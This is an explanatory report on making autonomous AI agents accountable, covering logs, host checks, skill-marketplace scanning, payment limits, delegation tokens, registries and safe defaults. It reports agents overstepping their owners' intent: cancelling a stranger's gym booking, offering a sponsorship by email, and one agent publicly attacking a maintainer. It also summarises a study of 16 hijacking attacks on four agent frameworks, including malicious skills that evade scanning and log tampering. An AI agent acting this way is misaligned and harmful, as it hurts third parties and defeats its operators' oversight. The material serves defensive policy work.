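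Activity logs kept by the company running an agent can help reveal harm that nobody could recognise at the time, such as a hiring agent's bias, which may show only after hundreds of decisions. The company can record what led to an action, and the service that the agent used can record the action's effects. Chan and colleagues point out that harm may appear long after an agent has stopped, and that its user may have started another with the same memory, so investigators may need old logs from several agents.

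In the gym case, a reliable log would have shown whether the agent cancelled the stranger's place before or after Andrew Bird asked about the waiting list. Monitoring could have stopped the cancellation, but only if someone had thought to write a rule against changing other people's bookings.

### Hosts and model-serving companies

An operator can avoid a large developer's oversight by downloading a model, or by combining models from several companies so that no single company sees enough to be concerned. For these cases, Chan and colleagues turn to the companies that own the machines an agent runs on and those that own the services it uses.

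A machine host knows who pays, how much computing power they use and where their traffic goes. It can check customers' identities, as banks do, and end their rentals. Large users tend to rent because running their own machines costs more. Chan and colleagues suggest that hosts look for very large deployments of agents and ask those customers to prove that they use identifiers or logs. Honest customers would have to do some paperwork and give up some privacy.

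Questioning customers who rent many processors would catch few small operators, because to a host, one processor running an agent looks much like one running a student's project. A fraudster could also split the work between hosts. If hosts questioned only customers who rented more than 50 processors, a fraudster could rent ten from each of six hosts and run 60 without being questioned. They could also avoid the checks by using stolen cards or hosts in other countries.

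Some companies host open-weight models and charge customers by the token. Although anyone can download these models, the hosting company can monitor an agent that uses its service and refuse the agent's requests, just as the original developer could. Honest customers may have requests refused by mistake, and they have to trust the company with their text. Customers who dislike that can look for a company that promises to store nothing. Some large cloud companies already offered this in 2024, while still checking for abuse in real time. A customer rejected by one company can go to another or run the model at home.

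### Skill marketplaces

A marketplace's operator can see each skill's code and instructions, the account that uploaded it and how often people installed it. The operator can also scan skills, remove bad ones and warn anyone who installed them. In early February 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish on ClawHub, OpenClaw's skill marketplace. That month VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, documented hundreds of malicious skills, and OpenClaw began using the service to scan the marketplace.

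Scanning works better for ordinary apps than for skills. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, explain that a skill mostly describes how to reach a goal, and the model chooses the steps when the skill runs. The same skill can therefore lead to different actions with a different model or conversation. A skill can also pass the scan because it contains nothing harmful, then download harmful code once someone installs it. In tests, this method worked on three of four frameworks and didn't apply to the fourth.

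Scanning skills causes delays and false alarms for the honest volunteers who write them. Suppose 1% of a marketplace's 40,000 skills are malicious, and a scanner catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. It would flag 360 malicious skills and 792 harmless ones, and miss 40 malicious ones. More than two-thirds of the flagged skills would be harmless, so the marketplace would need people to hear appeals. The scanner also wouldn't cover skills that operators install from elsewhere or that agents write themselves.

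Regulators can also use marketplace records to spot new risks. Stein tracked tools that let agents make transactions, as part of a trial with the British government's financial authorities. Such tracking can show early that these tools are spreading, and roughly in which countries. But a general tool that controls a web browser can also move money, and its description wouldn't identify it as a payment tool.

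### Payment services and websites

Banks and card companies usually have to know who their customers are, whether or not an agent is involved. They see the amount, recipient and time of each payment, but not the instruction that led to it. They can cap, delay or refuse a payment, and sometimes reverse it. A limit that the bank enforces works with any model, including one run at home, because the agent can't alter the bank's software. These controls will occasionally hold up a legitimate payment. Operators can avoid the limit by using cryptocurrency if the recipient accepts it.

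Chan and colleagues suggest that banks could refuse agents that lack an identifier from a trusted company. Other services could also require an identifier, for instance for access to a dedicated connection that is faster and more reliable than clicking through web pages. Many honest operators would choose that connection for convenience.

Dishonest operators could let an agent click through a website's ordinary pages and pass as human. Puzzles meant to keep out bots no longer separate people from capable AI, and agents may be able to fake identity documents or steal real ones. Website owners therefore gain most from checks that work without recognising an agent. At the gym, checking who owned a booking would have stopped a malicious person as well as Bird's agent, without affecting honest members.

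### Giving an agent its own key

Many people give their own passwords to their agents. *Back to the Future*, a post from the American standards agency NIST, calls this a gap in accountability. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates it.

A common standard called OAuth already allows something close to this. Suppose the shop owner wants an agent to read a calendar. The agent sends the owner to the calendar company's login page, which lists the access the agent is requesting. The owner logs in there and approves, so the agent never sees the password. The company then gives the agent a token, a digital pass with set permissions and an expiry date. The agent presents the token with every request, so the company can record its actions as the agent's rather than the owner's. The owner can cancel the token without changing the password.

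An ordinary token works for anyone who steals it. With a newer method called proof of possession, the agent must also show that it holds a secret key, so a copied token is useless on its own. Another extension allows narrower permissions, such as permission to make a single payment of up to $50 to a named supplier instead of access to the whole account.

Delegation works even if the model runs at home, because the calendar company issues and checks the token. But it doesn't ensure that the agent uses its permission sensibly. Several people who commented on NIST's post made this point, and one noted that an agent can stray from what its owner intended even when every identity is known and every permission is valid. A token to send email for Sebastian Heyneman would have let the agent offer the Davos sponsorship, just as his password did. With a token, though, the businessman would have learned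 that he was dealing with software if the mail service had passed that information on.

### Standards and registries

American work on agent identity has so far focused on companies. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project on identifying agents, linking them to users and recording what they do. The project would begin with agents inside an organisation, where managers have more control, and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. Agents run by individuals might be added later. At first, then, the project would not help a website that receives requests from a stranger's OpenClaw agent.

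The February paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In October NIST followed it with a set of design principles, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). But the NCCoE project's own page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still describes the work as a potential project and asks for comments. The government also has difficulty identifying its own agents. According to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), intelligence official Doug Cossa said agencies had no unified system for establishing an agent's identity.

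NIST thinks consumer agents are a harder case because a company has little control over a stranger's agent and may mistake it for a person. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group behind password-free logins, is working on credentials that tie an agent to its user, but NIST says this work is at an early stage. NIST also warns that people will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is easier.

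A registry could connect an agent's identifier to whoever is responsible for it. *Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026) lists GLEIF among the organisations trying to make agents' authority verifiable. GLEIF oversees a worldwide system of identity codes for companies and other legal entities. The five-person travel firm could link its agent to such a code fairly easily, but a hobbyist has no company to register.

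A registry for individuals could work like car number plates, which everyone can see but only some officials can trace to a name. Chan and colleagues propose a similar limit on agent records, where only someone who shows a compelling need or has an independent adjudicator's approval could see identifying details. Scott Shambaugh could then have applied for the name of Rathbun's operator without it being public from the start. An operator who expected a lawsuit would have good reason not to register, so websites or payment services would need to require registration.

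Another proposal is a free certificate service modelled on Let's Encrypt, the non-profit that helped make encrypted websites common. Hobbyists could then get an identifier for their agents without relying on a large AI company. But Let's Encrypt checks only that an applicant controls a web address. An equally light check for agents would confirm that an agent is the same one seen before, but would not identify who could be sued over its actions.

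### Proving that someone is human without naming them

Flanagan (2026), a digital identity specialist writing after an internet standards meeting, asks in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* why we want to identify agents at all, and what identification means for the people they act for. The answer depends on the service. A bank needs a name, while a discussion forum may only need to know that a thousand accounts don't belong to one person.

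*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential to address the forum's problem. An issuer, perhaps a government office, checks in person or against a document that the applicant is a real person. It gives each person at most one credential, which they keep on their phone. When they join a website, the phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the phone holds a valid credential without revealing which one.

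The website also needs to recognise someone who comes back. One way to do this is for the phone to calculate

pseudonym = F(secret number on the phone, name of the website)

where F is a function that nobody can practically run backwards. The same phone always gives the same pseudonym on the same website, so a banned user can't return under a new name. On another website the pseudonym is different, and the two websites can't link them, even with the issuer's help.

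This could make mass fraud more expensive. In the earlier example, a fraudster sent 10,000 fake invoices and made $1,500. Suppose the mail service allowed 100 business emails a month for each credential, and people rented out their credentials for $20 each. The fraudster would need 100 credentials, which would cost $2,000 and turn the $1,500 gain into a $500 loss. A shop that sends seven reminders would not reach the limit.

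The rental also shows the scheme's main weakness, which is that a credential's owner can let an agent use it. The credential proves that a person once qualified for it, but not that the person is at the keyboard. It also doesn't help a victim find someone to sue, because its purpose is to hide the owner's name. If several issuers each give a person one credential, the limit loosens further.

Adler and colleagues worry about people who can't get a credential, people who are afraid to speak because they don't trust its privacy, and the power held by issuers and by websites that require one. These problems are serious for a forum where political dissidents write, but less so for an account that sends bulk email, especially if the alternative is uploading a passport.

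### Platforms rewrite their rules

GitHub's terms of service ban accounts registered by bots, but allow a "machine account" if a person sets it up, accepts the terms and takes responsibility for what it does. In February 2026 GitHub also let projects turn off pull requests (proposed code changes) or accept them only from approved collaborators. Either option blocks unwanted agents whatever model they use, but it also blocks human beginners who hope to make a first contribution.

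Individual projects can be more selective. Shambaugh wrote that matplotlib required any new code to have a human behind it who could show they understood the change. That rule let him reject Rathbun's contribution, but it couldn't stop the agent from attacking him on its own website.

Shopping sites changed their rules too. From 20 February 2026, eBay's user agreement banned agents that try to place orders without human review, unless eBay had given permission. From March, Amazon required agents acting for its sellers to identify themselves and to stop if Amazon asked. These rules give each company a clear reason to close an account, and operators who break them might find it harder to claim they took reasonable care. The rules also let a dominant marketplace decide whose shopping agents its customers can use, which may serve its business as much as its customers' safety.

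### Safer settings in the framework

A framework's maintainers don't see individual agents at work, but they choose the default settings that thousands of operators never change. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *Defensible Design for OpenClaw*, consider such agents insecure by default. They propose a framework for safer design but don't claim to have tested it.

Safe defaults would give a new agent few permissions and no access to payments, and would make it ask before risky or irreversible acts. A stop button would end the agent's scheduled jobs and any copies it had started, as well as the agent itself. Stopping the copies is hard because, as Chan and colleagues note, nobody has a reliable way to tell when an agent has created another. Each account the agent opened would list an address where strangers could send complaints. Rathbun's operator could have set all this up in an evening, and would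 have had less to do if OpenClaw had come with these defaults.

Where a safety rule is enforced matters as much as its content. Pirch and colleagues point out that safety instructions in an agent's text files only guide the model, and later text can override them. An agent could therefore exceed a spending limit written in SOUL.md, whereas separate software that controls the payment tool could block the payment. Jadhav (2026) reports in *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* that Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform takes this second approach. It controls an agent's identity, authority and access while the agent runs, with optional monitoring in hardware.

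Pirch and colleagues tested 16 attacks on four frameworks, mostly with the recommended settings. The attacker could only send the agent messages or get it to install a malicious skill. Before each attack, the researchers reset the framework to the same clean state. A monitor in the operating system recorded whether the forbidden act, such as overwriting a protected file, took place. An attack counted as a success if it worked at least once in three attempts.

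| Framework | Successful attacks, out of those that applied | Successful attacks on the five isolation targets |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 16 of 16 | 5 |
| NemoClaw, which wraps OpenClaw in a sandbox | 11 of 16 | 1 |
| IronClaw, designed for security | 7 of 12 | 1 |
| Nanobot, designed to be small | 7 of 15 | 0 |

The comparison between OpenClaw and NemoClaw is the most useful, because NemoClaw runs the same agent inside a sandbox. The sandbox stopped attackers from stealing stored passwords, changing the agent's settings and rewriting its code. Nanobot got a perfect score on isolation, but its sandbox is off by default and the researchers switched it on. IronClaw did well partly because it lacks features that some of the attacks needed.

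All four frameworks let an attacker read another user's conversations and send messages to people the agent had no reason to contact. The privacy flaw matters mainly when a family or office shares an agent, but the messaging flaw could make anyone's agent send spam. Most of the attacks still worked when the researchers repeated them on IronClaw with different models, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5.

These results are good evidence that isolation makes hijacking harder. They don't show how much harm isolation prevents among real operators, and they don't cover approvals or spending limits. A framework's developers could find out by randomly assigning different default settings to new users who consent, and comparing how many report an unwanted payment, message or deletion. They would also need to count how many users switch the safeguards off.

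Approvals are the most likely to fail this way. NIST compares them to an attack in which criminals send so many login requests that a tired user finally accepts one. NIST also mentions having the owner approve a plan for the whole task instead, like a pilot's flight plan. That would work better for invoicing, where the steps are predictable, than for an open-ended job such as getting someone into Davos.

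Operators can delete home logs, and in the tests attackers could also alter them in three of the four frameworks. To make changes detectable, a framework could send an outside service a daily fingerprint of the log, which is a short code calculated from its contents. The service would never see the log itself, but any later change to the log would produce a different code. This would help an honest operator prove what happened, but a dishonest operator could turn the feature off.

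Guidance on responding to incidents is also mostly for larger organisations. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends preparing ways to shut agents down, protect the monitors, keep evidence and contact anyone affected. It is voluntary and mainly for those who train or test highly capable agents, although it may also apply to those who deploy them. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users as something still to clarify.

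### Who pays for accountability?

Nearly every check that helps a victim find an operator also exposes details of the operator's life. An agent that handles a person's email, health appointments and shopping leaves a record of all three. Chan and colleagues warn that a few companies own most rented computing power, so watching their customers would amount to watching much of society. These records could also leak, or a government could demand them.

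Checks can also push people towards the largest companies. If 60 websites each asked for ten minutes of registration, a hobbyist would spend ten hours registering, while a company could register one agent on behalf of a million customers. Hobbyists might give up and use the company's agent, even if it worked badly in their language or collected more data than they liked. A large provider would then supervise more small operators, which might reduce harm but would also give that provider more power over what agents may do.

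Chan and colleagues suggest limiting identifiers to risky services and prioritising them for business use over personal use. They also suggest that courts count compliance in an operator's favour when deciding liability, instead of banning everyone who doesn't comply. That seems the fairest approach for small operators. Reading a public web page shouldn't require any identification. Sending thousands of messages could require proof that a human is behind them, and moving other people's money could require a name.

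The table applies these tools to the three ways of running an agent.

| Tool | Hosted model | Open-weight model on rented machines | Open-weight model at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier added by whoever runs the model | Provider can add it | Operator's choice | Operator's choice |
| Monitoring of the model's text | Works | Host normally can't read it | Doesn't work |
| Host's customer checks | Provider can check | Work, mainly for large users | Don't work |
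| Logs outside the operator's control | Provider and services | Host's billing records and services | Services only |
| Marketplace screening | Works for skills installed there | Same | Same |
| Delegation tokens | Work if the service insists | Same | Same |
| Personhood credentials | Limit accounts, but owners can lend them | Same | Same |
| Payment limits | Work unless the operator avoids the payment service | Same | Same |
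| Websites' own security checks | Work | Work | Work |
| Safe defaults | Work until the operator removes them | Same | Same |

Safe defaults are the only tool in the last column that limits what an agent does before it reaches anyone else's service. They can protect strangers from a careless owner's agent, and the owner from hijackers. A fraudster will remove them, so when someone deliberately misuses a model at home, the public has to rely on the mail services, banks and websites that the agent needs.
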